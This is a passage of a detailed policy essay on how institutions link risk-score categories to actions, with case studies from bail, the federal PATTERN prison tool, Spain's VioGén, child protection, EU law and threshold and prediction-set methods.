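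Putting a teenager in the right category helps only if the response works. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes tests with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch of the teen version. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts, and no alerts arrived. These accounts were already linked to parents, so a more accurate age estimate would not have fixed the missing alerts.

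## How binding should the link from category to action be?

ChatGPT switches users to the teen version as soon as it predicts they are under 18, and a person gets involved only if the user objects. Most institutions put a person between the category and the response, but how much that person can change varies widely. Kentucky releases some people from jail before a judge reviews their case. Workers in a Colorado child-protection office see a score with no prescribed response.

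### Release without a judge

A Kentucky program automatically releases people arrested for certain low-level offenses. Eligibility depends on the charge, not an AI score, so the program is a test of a binding rule more than of a prediction. In *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, Albright found that the program cut the hours people spent in detention by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and rearrests did not change significantly.

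If the average stay had been one day, automatically releasing 1,000 people would have spared them 430 days in jail and led about 33 more of them to miss court. Many people would accept one more missed court date for every 13 days of jail avoided, especially if text reminders could prevent some of the missed dates.

A judge might have spotted some of those 33 in advance. But when Kentucky only recommended release, its judges kept requiring money bail in most cases. An automatic rule also spares any single judge the blame if a released person misses court.

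The program is easier to defend because its mistakes do little harm, since a court can reschedule a missed hearing. A rule that automatically detained people would need much stronger evidence, because someone wrongly jailed for a week can't get that time back.

### One point on a prison scale

The First Step Act of 2018 lets federal prisoners earn credits toward leaving prison early, unless their offense disqualifies them. They earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days in good standing, or 15 days once two assessments in a row have put them at minimum or low risk. They generally need to be at one of those two levels to use the credits as well. According to GAO's *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 audit by the US Congress's watchdog, people at medium or high risk must petition the warden to use their credits. The Act lets the warden agree only if the prisoner has tried in good faith to lower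 the risk, is unlikely to reoffend and would not endanger society.

The level comes from a tool called PATTERN, which adds up points for 15 items, such as age, criminal history and conduct in prison, to produce two scores. The general score predicts any arrest or return to federal prison within three years of release, and the violence score predicts an arrest for a violent act. Each score gives a level, and the person is assigned the higher one.

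The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) includes the scoring guide. For men, "low" runs from 6 to 39 on the general scale and "medium" from 40 to 54. On the violence scale, "low" runs from 8 to 24 and "medium" from 25 to 31. The guide gives these points to an invented prisoner who scores zero on every item not listed:

| Item | General score | Violence score |
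|---|---|---|
| Aged 35 | 21 | 12 |
| 4 to 6 criminal history points | 16 | 6 |
| Minor violence five to ten years ago | 3 | 6 |
| No high school diploma and not in a class | 0 | 0 |
| History of drug abuse and no treatment completed | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 (medium) | 24 (low) |

This man is at medium risk because of his general score. Enrolling in a high school equivalency class would take one point off each total and put him at low risk. Over 900 days, he would earn 300 days of credit at medium risk and need the warden's approval to use any of them. At low risk, he would earn more than 400 and wouldn't need that approval.

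Even that one point is open to interpretation. PATTERN's developers counted only people who had started the class, but the Bureau of Prisons also counts those on the waiting list. The same man could therefore be rated "medium" in the validation study and "low" by the Bureau.

He has other ways to lower his score, though he doesn't control all of them. Completing one program takes off three points, but GAO reports that only 10 programs and one other activity affect the score. Its auditors read 16 prisoners' files and found that 10 of the prisoners had waited more than two years for at least one program. Turning 41 would take off seven points, more than completing three programs.

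The rule about the higher level also affects who has access to the credits. Among 35,136 men released in the 2019 fiscal year, 7.0% were at medium or high risk only on the general scale and 4.5% only on the violence scale, so about one in nine would have lost access because of a single scale. For women the figure was 13%, almost all because of the general scale.

Within three years, 31.4% of the men at low general risk had been arrested or returned to prison, compared with 58.9% of those at medium risk. The levels clearly separate groups, but a man with 39 points and a man with 40 are much more alike than those averages suggest. "Low" is also relative, since the rate in PATTERN's low tier is slightly above the 30% rate in the "high" tier of the earlier example of 1,000 people.

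### Errors in the scale, and a new cut point

The Bureau began using PATTERN in January 2020. A year later, the first official review found discrepancies in how the developers had scored, coded and specified the risk items. The Bureau corrected typing errors in the published scoring forms, but the Justice Department postponed recalculating the points until it had consulted outside experts. Until a rebuilt version arrived in April 2022, more than two years after PATTERN's introduction, the Bureau assessed people with points that came partly from faulty data. Prison staff also calculated each reassessment by hand until August 2021.

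The attorney general also moved the cut points on the general scales in April 2022. According to the federal court ruling *Frank Delorenzo v. Corey Nunley* (Ballou, 2025), the change raised the line between low and medium risk so that more people could earn and use credits. The National Institute of Justice says the change reduced the tool's racial impact.

A new cut point changes how many people are in each level but not how outcomes differ between groups with the same score. Black men were still 6.6 percentage points less likely to be arrested or returned to prison than white men with the same general score, Hispanic men were 4.3 points less likely, and Native American men were 12.5 points more likely. On the violence scale, the error for Black men is in the opposite direction: they were 4.9 points more likely to have a violent arrest than white men with the same score. The two errors don't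 cancel out because only the higher of a man's two levels counts. If the general scale puts him one level too high, a violence score that is too low can't bring him down.

The institute would like to predict reconvictions instead of arrests, which might remove some of the difference. It does not yet know whether the Bureau can supply the data.

### Binding in one direction

The Bureau acts on the risk category more reliably when it keeps people in prison than when it lets them leave. BOP Reform's *Following the Law Is Not Decarceration* (2026), an article on a campaign website, quotes another GAO audit, which covered people who had earned enough credits to move to a halfway house or home confinement between March and December 2024. The Bureau failed to apply all the credits for 21,190 of the 29,934 people (71%). A low-risk prisoner has met the rule's condition but may still wait for a bed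 or paperwork.

Prisoners have challenged the rule in court, mostly without success. In *Ivoree Tinsley v. C. Carter* (U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, October 2025), the petitioner had earned 200 days of credit but was rated high risk in three assessments. He argued that judges no longer have to accept an agency's reading of an unclear law, a change the Supreme Court made in *Loper Bright* (2024). The court held that this law is clear and that the Bureau had not interpreted it, because Congress itself reserved the use of credits for people at minimum or low risk. The Fourth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a similar claim in *Timothy Torok v. Crystal Carter* (2025), and the Ninth Circuit ruled against a prisoner at medium risk in 2026.

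Delorenzo's case shows that a prisoner may gain little from improving. He cut his general score from 68 to 55 in a year but calculated that he could not reach "low" before his release. The Act promises every prisoner a meaningful opportunity to reduce their classification. Ballou found that Delorenzo had that opportunity because he was one point from "medium", and wrote that the law does not promise "a meaningful opportunity to reduce their sentences".

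But Ballou considered only the general score. Delorenzo's violence score was 40, and "high" starts at 32 on that scale, so lowering his general score by one point would not have changed his overall level.

Challenges have a better chance when the obstacle comes from the Bureau's own regulations. Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Habeas Corpus* (2026) reports an appeals court ruling about a prisoner who says he earned about 150 credits before he reached his assigned prison. The Bureau refused to count them because it had not yet assessed him, and the lower court must now examine the regulation behind that refusal under *Loper Bright*. Prisoners may lose even this route, because the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) agreed in June to decide whether they can use a habeas petition, the procedure in all these cases, to seek earlier transfer to a halfway house or home confinement.

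### An old label in a pandemic

In March 2020, when PATTERN had been in use for about two months, Attorney General William Barr asked the Bureau to send more prisoners home because of Covid-19. His memo listed several factors to consider, including age, health and the PATTERN score, but it ruled out priority for any prisoner who scored above "minimum".

PATTERN predicts recidivism in the three years after release. The Bureau needed to know whether someone would behave for some months under supervision at home, and how likely that person was to die of Covid-19 in prison. The score has no item for health. It falls with age, but on the current scale a man over 60 with a long criminal record gets 40 points for the record alone, which is enough for "medium" unless items such as a diploma or completed programs lower his total.

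The memo also set a stricter standard than the First Step Act, which accepts low risk as well as minimum. Under the current version of the tool, only 11% of the men released in fiscal year 2019 were at minimum risk at their last assessment, while another 39% were at low risk. By the logic of the threshold probability, the standard should have been looser, because the virus made staying in prison more harmful and so raised the risk of reoffending needed to justify keeping someone there.

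The Bureau later began to consider people at low risk too. According to the Justice Department, well under 1% of the people the Bureau sent home during the pandemic returned to prison for a new crime. The Bureau had chosen them for their low risk, so this doesn't show how others would have behaved, but it doesn't suggest that the standard was too loose.

Anyone reusing a category should check whether its outcome, its time period and the consequences of each kind of mistake fit the new use. None of them fit in this case, but every prisoner's file already contained the label.

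### Spain's protection levels

Spanish police have used a system called VioGén since 2007 to decide how to protect women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire about the attack, the man and the woman's circumstances, and the software calculates a risk level. For most of its history, the system had five levels, from "unappreciated" (no specific risk found) to "extreme". The level determines how soon the police must reassess the case and the minimum protection they must provide, which ranges from information and occasional calls to a constant police guard. Officers can raise the level but not lower it.

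Officers rarely change the level the software assigns. Eticas, an organization in Barcelona that audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the software's level in 95% of cases. It also found that only one in seven women who asked the police for protection in 2021 received it. Eticas relied on public figures and interviews because the Interior Ministry did not give it access to the system's data.

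The New York Times reported in 2024 on a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom the system had assessed. It had rated the risk as negligible or low in 55 of those cases. This doesn't by itself prove that the software ranks cases badly because, as in the earlier example, a low tier can account for many of the events when it holds so many people. It does show that a low level is a poor reason to offer almost no protection. A new version of the system, introduced in January 2025, dropped the "unappreciated" level, so every woman who reports is now rated at least low risk.

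Officers keep the risk level VioGén assigns in 95% of cases, but this doesn't prove that they defer to the software, since they might have chosen the same level without it. In Dane County, commissioners usually agreed with the tool even when they couldn't see its recommendation. Nobody has published a similar comparison for VioGén.

Letting officers raise the level makes sense when missing a danger is much worse than protecting someone needlessly, but it can't help many people if officers do so in only 5% of cases. In the earlier example, 30 of the 600 people in the low tier have the event. If officers raised the level for 5% of the tier, or 30 people, chosen at random, they would reach one or two of the people who have the event. If they knew enough to pick people at three times the average risk, they would reach four or five.

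### Target ratings in Gaza

Under pressure, people can also come to follow a formally advisory rating almost automatically, as Israeli officers are alleged to have done. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender rated people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. According to the report, the system marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, and officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, although they knew that about 10% of the identifications were wrong. The Israeli military disputes this account, saying that it doesn't use AI to identify terrorists, that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Outsiders can't settle the dispute because they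 can't inspect the system or the decision records.

### A score with no response attached

By contrast, workers in the child-protection trial in *Better Together?* were free to ignore the tool's score. The trial ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Each weekday morning, teams of about five workers discussed new reports of abuse or neglect and chose about 30% of them to investigate. For a random half of households, the team could also look up each child's score from 1 to 20. Households that were reported again stayed in the same group.

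The score predicts placement in foster care, as the Allegheny tool's does. It depends mainly on the household's past contact with the agency and doesn't use the new allegation. Workers therefore had good reasons to depart from it. State law requires them to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history, and it doesn't let them investigate a family with a long history if the new report doesn't describe abuse or neglect.

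The researchers tracked the kinds of hospital visits associated with maltreatment. They combined six measures into an index of harm, which was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams could see the score (p = 0.046). Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children (p = 0.068). The share of children with extremely high harm, defined as the top 1% of the whole sample, fell from about 1.5% to 0.6%.

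This evidence is promising but not conclusive. The researchers chose the six measures in advance but not the way they combined them. All six moved in the right direction, but none was statistically significant at the usual 5% level by itself. In 11% of the cases meant to have a score, a fault kept the team from seeing it. Those children did no better than the comparison group, which supports the idea that the score itself made the difference.

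Teams that saw the scores did not simply follow them. They investigated no more families overall than teams without the scores, and no more of the high-scoring children. In both groups, a child with the highest score, 20, was about as likely to be investigated as a child with a low one. One reason is that in the previous year the agency had already investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children, so another visit might have added little. The researchers think workers considered which children a visit would help, which critics of risk categories say a prediction can't show.

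Notes from the meetings suggest that the score helped workers spend less effort piecing together a family's history and pay more attention to what had changed, such as who now lived in the home. The benefits came mostly in reports that were complicated or that the workers were unsure about.

The score may also have reduced unequal treatment. Without it, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average risk than other children with similar scores, but the rates were similar when teams had the score. The study included only 170 Black children, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

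The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the county had required an investigation above a certain score. They conclude that this rule would probably have protected children less well and treated groups less equally. They calculated this from the trial data rather than testing it in an experiment, because the county couldn't legally let the algorithm decide alone.

The trial provides only limited support for graded estimates. The screen showed that a score of 15 meant a 14% chance of foster care and a score of 20 meant 48%, but workers seem to have discussed only the scores.

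### When the score counts as the decision

Under European law, how people use a score matters as well as who signs the decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and seriously affect someone. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice applied this rule to SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose score had led a lender to refuse a woman a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

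Otherwise, neither company would have been answerable, because the lender couldn't explain the score and the agency could say it had decided nothing. When such decisions are allowed, the person usually has the right to contest the result and have a human reconsider it. The court did not say how strong the reliance on the score must be. A 95% acceptance rate like VioGén's would be an obvious warning sign, although police systems like VioGén fall under a separate EU directive.

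An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025, the court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in terms she could understand, of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data to reach the result. A formula alone isn't enough. It may help to tell the person how different data would have changed the outcome. For a tool with cut points, that means saying how far the person was from the cut point. If the company claims a trade secret, a court or regulator must weigh that claim against the person's right to an explanation.

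The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including many used in policing, credit scoring and emergency triage. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Those people must also be made aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Institutions that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to December 2, 2027, as The National Law Review reported. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now August 2, 2028.

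Under a 2016 US law, some software that advises clinicians is exempt from medical device rules if the clinician can independently review the reasons for a recommendation. The Food and Drug Administration's earlier guidance treated a single specific recommendation, rather than a list of options, as a reason to regulate the software. In January 2026, the agency relaxed this position, saying it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for that reason alone when only one option is clinically appropriate.

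The American test is whether a clinician could check the advice, while the European test, from the SCHUFA ruling, is how much people actually rely on it. The European test seems better suited to busy institutions, because a triage nurse with a full waiting room may have no time to read the reasons for the advice, even if they are all on the screen.

### What the person at the last step can add

Discretion reduced harm in Colorado under favorable conditions. The workers knew about the allegation, which was not an input to the model. They had time to discuss it with colleagues, and nobody penalized them for ignoring a score. They could choose the response that suited the family.

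A person who sees only the information the model used can add little beyond catching obvious mistakes. Giving that person the final word may still be useful to the institution, because it can say that a human decided. If an officer has 20 seconds to decide, or has to explain only the decisions that go against the tool, the officer takes responsibility for a choice that the tool's designers have largely made.

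Federal wardens have some discretion to depart from a prisoner's risk category. A warden may know that a medium-risk prisoner has changed in ways that the risk tool, PATTERN, doesn't count. But wardens, like judges deciding on bail, risk more blame for releasing someone than for refusing. The right to petition a warden protects prisoners only if some petitions succeed, so the Bureau of Prisons should publish how many petitions wardens receive and grant.

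When the person at the last step has no extra information and no time, an automatic rule with a quick appeal is often better than a human decision in name only, provided that mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, as is mostly true in Kentucky's release program. The officials who wrote the rule then have to defend it. When a mistaken action could deprive someone of their freedom or their life, the institution has to give the person at the last step the time, information and authority to disagree. If it can't, it shouldn't link that action to the category.

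## How to design the categories

An institution determines most of a category's effects before assigning anyone to it, when it chooses the response to each category, the outcome to predict, the cut points and the names. The order of these choices matters because where "high" should begin depends on what "high" will trigger.

### List the responses first

The institution should list the actions it can take to help or restrict a person, and create a separate category only where the action changes. A county that offers court reminders, monthly meetings and weekly meetings needs three categories. A fourth would not correspond to any additional action but could still do harm, since a judge may jail someone labeled "very high risk" who would otherwise have gone home with weekly meetings. An emergency department that sends patients in Levels 4 and 5 to the same fast track should merge those levels,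 unless staff use the difference to decide whom to see first.

Supporters of graded estimates would object that people also make decisions the institution never listed. Wynants and colleagues give the example of couples with fertility problems, who value an estimate of their chance of pregnancy even when the model is only moderately good. But they also say risk groups are useful in emergencies, when there is no time to deliberate. Printing the estimate next to the category would answer most of this objection.

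### Keep different outcomes apart

Outcomes that call for different responses need separate categories. If a pretrial risk tool puts missed court dates and assaults in one category, whoever chooses the response can't tell which one to try to prevent, and a text message may prevent a missed court date but not an assault. ADNEX, a model for ovarian tumors, avoids this problem by giving separate risks for benign tumors and for each of four classes of malignant ones.

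Officials who want a single fixed table may find separate scores for missed hearings and violence cumbersome. Three levels of each make nine combinations, and one overall level is quicker to look up. A simpler option is to base each response only on the score for the outcome it addresses. The missed-hearing score could determine reminders and the violence score could determine supervision, which requires six entries instead of nine.

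### Set cut points from costs and measured effects

To set the threshold probability, the institution needs to estimate the downsides of the response and how much loss it prevents. Wynants and colleagues suggest asking clinicians how many unneeded interventions they would accept to find one real case, which they can answer without a formula. For ovarian cancer, an answer of 16 gives a threshold of 1/(1 + 16), or about 6%, the same as the threshold from their estimates of harm. A more cautious person might choose a threshold as low as 1%.

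Picking a round number is a poor substitute for this exercise. Two common intensive-care scores have a cut point at 3.5 mg/dL of creatinine, a substance that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) found that patients' risk of death rose with creatinine up to about that level and then fell, although worse kidney function should mean more deaths. The paper suggests this is because doctors treat patients above the cut point more aggressively, and that some patients below it might benefit from the same care. The hospital records can't prove this, because nobody assigned the treatment at random.

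Critics of risk-based restrictions would point out that most courts can't take this step yet because they have no measure of what their conditions achieve.

### Fixed or percentile cut points

A cut point can be set at a risk level, so that everyone above that level goes in the top category, or at a percentile, so that a fixed share of people do. The hospital in the 2019 health-care study used a percentile, selecting patients above the 97th.

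Suppose a tool labels the riskiest 10% of people "high risk". Among the 1,000 people in the earlier example, those are the 100 people at 30%. If 60 of them move away and 60 low-risk people replace them, 60 people at 21% will be relabeled "high risk" although nothing about them has changed. With a fixed cut point at 25%, they would keep their old label and the high tier would shrink to 40 people.

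Percentile categories keep the workload steady, which suits help that only a limited number of people can receive. They are hard to justify for restrictions, since a defendant could face stricter supervision only because other defendants became safer. There is also always a top 10%, even when nobody's risk justifies the response. Fixed cut points avoid both problems but may assign 250 people to a program with 150 places.

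An institution can use a fixed cut point to decide who qualifies and a ranking to decide who goes first. People who qualify but have to wait should then get the label "qualifies, no place yet" instead of "low risk".

### A hard limit on places

Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness*, express a similar idea in a formula:

τ* = max(τ_free, τ(C))

Here τ_free is the threshold the institution would choose if it had unlimited places, and τ(C) is the threshold that keeps the share of people selected within the capacity C. The institution uses whichever is stricter. To find τ_free, the method minimizes

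α × FNR + β × FPR + γ × Δ.

FNR is the share of people with the event whom the threshold misses, and FPR is the share of people without it whom the threshold selects. Δ is the largest gap between groups in the share of events caught. The institution chooses the weights α, β and γ.

These weights are not the costs in the threshold-probability formula. If α and β are equal and γ is zero, the best threshold for a calibrated model is the base rate, 10.5% in the example, however much the response costs. An institution that knows its costs would do better to use its threshold probability as τ_free.

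Singh and colleagues tested the rule on public data about income, reoffending and diabetes, with places for 25% of people. Capacity determined the threshold in 80.8% of 9,000 test configurations, but that share depends heavily on the weights. It was 32% when the weight on missed cases was 0.5 and 100% when it was 3 or more, so the overall figure doesn't show how often capacity determines the threshold in real agencies.

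In the reoffending data, the rule caught 40.9% of the people who reoffended, compared with about 25% for a random choice. The share it caught differed by 31.7 percentage points between African American defendants and others. When capacity sets the threshold, raising the weight γ no longer moves it, so the institution can't use γ to narrow the gap. Singh and colleagues use one threshold for everyone because American law forbids separate cutoffs by race or sex in some fields, including employment tests.

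The rule assumes calibrated scores and needs a way to break ties. Suppose an agency has 150 places for the 1,000 people, its response is fully effective, and the costs are still 1 per response and 6 per event. At the threshold of 16.7%, 250 people qualify: 100 with a score of 30% and 150 with a score of 21%. No threshold fills exactly 150 places, because a threshold of 21% selects all 250 people and any higher one selects at most 100.

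Serving only the high tier gains 80 and leaves 50 places empty. Giving those places to people at 21% adds 50 × (0.21 × 6 − 1), or 13, for a total of 93. The model can't distinguish among the 150 people at 21%, so a lottery is a reasonable way to choose. With the old medium tier, whose average risk was 15%, filling the 50 places at random from that tier would lose 5, for a total of 75.

In *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, Singh, Shah and Vickers call the benefit achievable within resource limits the "realized net benefit". Here it corresponds to the gain of 93, compared with 119 if the agency had room for all 250.

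The answer changes if the response works less well.

| Share of events prevented | High tier only | High tier plus 50 people at 21% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +80 | +93 |
| 80% | +44 | +44.4 |
| 60% | +8 | −4.2 |
| 50% | −10 | −28.5 |

Below about 79%, the agency should leave the 50 places empty, and below about 56% it should serve nobody. This may be hard to accept because empty places look like waste.

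The response may also work better for some people than for others. If it prevents half of the events in the high tier but all of them in the 21% group, the agency does best by giving all 150 places to the 21% group, for a gain of 39. Ranking people by risk would fill the places in the wrong order. *Targeting resources efficiently and justifiably by combining causal machine learning and theory* proposes allocating a limited resource by its estimated effect on each group or person, while keeping the estimates consistent with what experts know about the direction of the effects. Critics who say that prediction isn't prevention have been asking for something like this, but this approach requires far more data than a risk score does.

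### Point scores built for net benefit

Developers usually train a model to be accurate and check later, if at all, whether it would improve decisions. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of machine learning in cardiac surgery, finds that most published models in the field come with no evidence that they would. Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, make usefulness the goal of the training itself. For N people and a threshold p, they use the standard formula

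net benefit = TP/N − FP/N × p/(1 − p).

TP is the number of people above the threshold who have the event, and FP is the number above it who don't. For the high tier and a threshold of one in six, the net benefit is 0.030 − 0.070 × 0.2, or 0.016. Multiplying that by 1,000 people and by 5, the net gain from each needed response, gives 80 again.

The method searches for whole-number points that maximize a weighted sum of the net benefits at several thresholds, minus a penalty for each factor it uses. Chi and Birbil illustrate it with data on 150,000 borrowers, where the predicted event is a payment at least 90 days late within two years.

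| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Any earlier late payment | 9 |
| Share of available credit in use | 10 × the share, up to 15 |
| Eight or more open credit lines and loans | 1 |
| At least one real estate loan | −1 |
| Aged 52 or older | −2 |

A 40-year-old who uses 40% of the available credit and once paid late has 13 points, if the other factors don't apply. Totals of 10 to 14 mean a risk of 14.0%. Without the late payment, the total is 4 and the risk is 2.8%. A lender with a threshold of 10% would review only the first application more closely.

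On eight public datasets, the scorecards' net benefit was not significantly higher than that of standard models. But they used significantly fewer factors than ordinary logistic regression, and on the borrower data, four factors gave almost the same net benefit as eight. The advantage is therefore that applicants can check the card by hand, with little or no loss in the quality of decisions.

The method assumes that the factors can be added together, that new cases resemble the old ones, and that the institution chose sensible thresholds and weights. It also counts the full benefit of every true positive, as if the response always worked.

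### Name the category after what was measured

A good category name gives the outcome, the rate and the period, for example "14 in 100 children with this score entered foster care within two years". The screen in *Better Together?* shows this information, but less prominently than a number labeled "risk category".

Supporters of fixed categories fairly object that staff need short labels and agencies need shared ones. Minnesota's supervision table addresses this by putting the reoffending rate next to "Level V". Critics of risk categories argue that a more accurate name isn't enough, because it doesn't justify the action taken in response.

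### Provide for missing information

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a model called the AHA to decide who should get housing help first. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024) describes what the county does when it knows little about a person. Each record shows whether the person has had an identifier in the county's database for at least 90 days. If not, staff must also use a short questionnaire. They must do the same for people who moved to the county recently, haven't lived there consistently or are fleeing domestic violence. The county then ranks the person by the higher of the AHA and questionnaire scores.

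Using the higher score benefits people here because it moves them up the queue for help. In a court, the same rule would penalize defendants for having little information on file.

The AHA still produces a score for someone with almost no history, so a reader could mistake missing data for low need. An output of "not enough information" would prevent that, but it needs its own response, such as an interview within two days, and a rule for what happens in the meantime. Otherwise staff will decide for themselves what it means, as Virginia judges did when they read a missing score as a refusal to cooperate.

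Officials who value consistency may worry that staff will use this output to avoid hard cases. Allegheny County requires workers to record a reason whenever they use the questionnaire, which makes this easier to detect.

### Several labels instead of one

When the available information doesn't point to one label, a tool can return a prediction set, which contains every label that remains plausible. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies systems that show the most likely label and every other label with a probability of at least 1 − λ. The expert has to choose from that set. Suppose a triage nurse uses such a system, and its model gives a patient a 10% chance of belonging in Level 2, 55% in Level 3, 30% in Level 4 and 5% in Level 5. If λ is 0.75, the nurse must choose Level 3 or 4. If λ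 is 0.9, the nurse can also choose Level 2, and if λ is 1, the nurse can choose any level.

A smaller set helps when it removes wrong answers. It does harm when the nurse would have correctly chosen Level 2 but the set leaves it out. Straitouri and colleagues call this counterfactual harm, and they limit it using n past cases that experts decided alone and for which the right answer is known. If the experts were right but the set would have excluded their answer in k of those cases, the method accepts that value of λ only if

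(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the highest average rate of harm that the institution will tolerate. With 999 past cases and a limit of 1%, k can be at most 9.

The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the old ones. It also assumes that an expert who finds the right label in a larger set would find it in a smaller set that still contains it. Nobody can verify the second assumption, because the same expert can't judge the same case twice as if for the first time. An experiment can test a weaker assumption, that smaller sets make success at least as likely on average, but it gives only a range for the harm, often a wide one.

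Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on people who sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories. Every setting that removed options caused some harm, and the settings with the highest accuracy exceeded a 1% limit on harm. The method also treats all mistakes as equally bad. In triage, it would count sending a heart attack patient to the fast track for minor cases the same as sending a patient with a sprained ankle to the ordinary queue.

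Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, let the expert go first. The expert proposes a set of labels, and the tool then removes unlikely ones and adds likely ones that the expert missed. Their method keeps a label y if

1 − p(y) ≤ b for a label the expert proposed, or 1 − p(y) ≤ a for any other label.

Here p(y) is the label's probability. The tool sets b so that it rarely removes a right answer the expert had, and a so that it usually recovers one the expert missed. With b at 0.95 and a at 0.75, if the nurse proposes Levels 2 and 3, the final set is Levels 2, 3 and 4. Level 2 stays because the nurse suggested it. In tests on images, medical cases and numerical predictions, suitable limits produced joint sets that were smaller than either the expert's or the tool's own, contained the right answer more often, or both. The limits apply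 only to the set, so the nurse can still choose the wrong label from it.

Both methods treat the right answer as fixed, whatever the institution does. Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, drop that assumption by building a separate set of plausible outcomes C(x, a) for each response a to a person with features x. They choose the response with the best worst case:

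argmax over a of the minimum of u(a, y) for y in C(x, a),

where u is the value of an outcome y under that response. Suppose a reminder could lead to a kept appointment (0) or a missed one (−2), while detention could lead to a kept job (−1) or a lost one (−5). The rule chooses the reminder, because its worst case is −2. The method promises that the set for the chosen response will contain the actual outcome with a stated probability. An institution would need data on people who received each response, and Zheng and Jin's only real-world test so far is an email-marketing experiment.

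Prediction sets suit tasks with several labels better than yes-or-no risks. With λ at 0.9, the set for everyone with a 21% or 30% risk in the 1,000-person example is "event or no event", which doesn't help a judge. A set with two levels also doesn't work with a rule that assigns one response to each category. A hospital could solve this by treating patients according to the most urgent level in the set until a doctor has seen them.

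### List the permitted uses and set an expiry date

Allegheny County also has two child-welfare tools that make similar predictions but lead to different responses. Saxena and colleagues explain that a high enough score on the Allegheny Family Screening Tool requires staff to accept the report for investigation unless a supervisor goes through an override process. A high score on the other tool, Hello Baby, leads to an offer of support that the family can refuse. A list of permitted uses should rule out opening an investigation because of a Hello Baby score.

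The list should also name forbidden uses. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* presents a model that predicts which neurocritical care patients will die in the hospital. When the researchers tested it on outside data, nearly 70% of the patients it classified as high risk survived to discharge. The researchers warn that the high-risk threshold should not be used to limit treatment or withdraw life support. Doctors who used it that way could also cause the deaths the model predicted.

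A label should expire no later than the end of the period it covers. A prediction about the next six months is of no use in the seventh, but it will stay in the file, where someone may use it for a new purpose, as the attorney general did with PATTERN levels during the pandemic. Cut points need a review date. Lengerich and colleagues compared intensive-care records from three decades and found that sudden rises in the risk of death at ages 50, 55 and 60 had become smoother, but the rise at 80 remained. They recommend reassessing clinical protocols continuously.

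People can't plan around a rule that changes often. Announcing the review dates in advance would preserve most of the predictability of a fixed rule.

### Ask for more evidence before severe responses

This last step is useful because the threshold formula relies on estimates of a response's cost and effect, and either may be wrong. A supporter of graded estimates might say that the step counts severity twice, since the formula already assigns a severe response a high cost, but the formula doesn't account for errors in those estimates. If reminders turn out to prevent nothing, the county can stop sending them and has lost little, but it can't undo detention.

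A reasonable estimate and some monitoring are therefore enough to start sending reminders. Mandatory supervision should require both proof that the scores are calibrated locally and a measured effect, preferably from a randomized trial. For detention or the withdrawal of life support, the institution needs evidence about the individual, however good its evidence about the group is. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI similarly had a stricter test for calling the police than for banning an account.

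People who fear the next attack or killing will object that people can also die while everyone waits for evidence. This is a strong argument for starting protective measures without waiting, if they burden nobody much. A woman who asks the Spanish police for protection loses little if they check on her more often than necessary, so the police don't need evidence from a trial before they start.

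## How to audit the categories and what they trigger

An accuracy audit checks whether people with higher scores have the predicted event more often, and may also check whether the stated risks are accurate. Its result can be the same whether a county responds to "high risk" with a text message or with jail, and wherever the cut points between categories are. To find harm from the responses or the cut points, an auditor has to follow people from the score to the category, the response and the outcome.

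### The records an auditor needs

| Record | What an auditor can't do without it |
|---|---|
| Score | Find the people close to a cut point |
| Category | Know what the decision-maker saw |
| Response the rule assigned | Separate the rule's effect from staff's choices |
| Response the person received | Tell a response that failed from one that never happened |
| Override and the reason for it | Learn what staff think the tool gets wrong |
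| Outcome | Check whether the response helped |
| Later uses of the label | Find harm in another office or years afterwards |

Each entry also needs a date and the version of the tool, because cut points change, as PATTERN's did in 2022.

Agencies often fail to record how they respond to a label. Wisconsin ran a dropout warning system for schools from 2012 to 2023, but Liu and colleagues report that nobody systematically collected data on the help students got because of it. If a label made no difference, the state couldn't tell whether the help had failed or had never been given.

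The reasons for overrides are useful too. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) uses verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The workers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to very high or low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm put too much weight on the past and lacked context. A developer can check such complaints against outcomes only if someone has recorded them.

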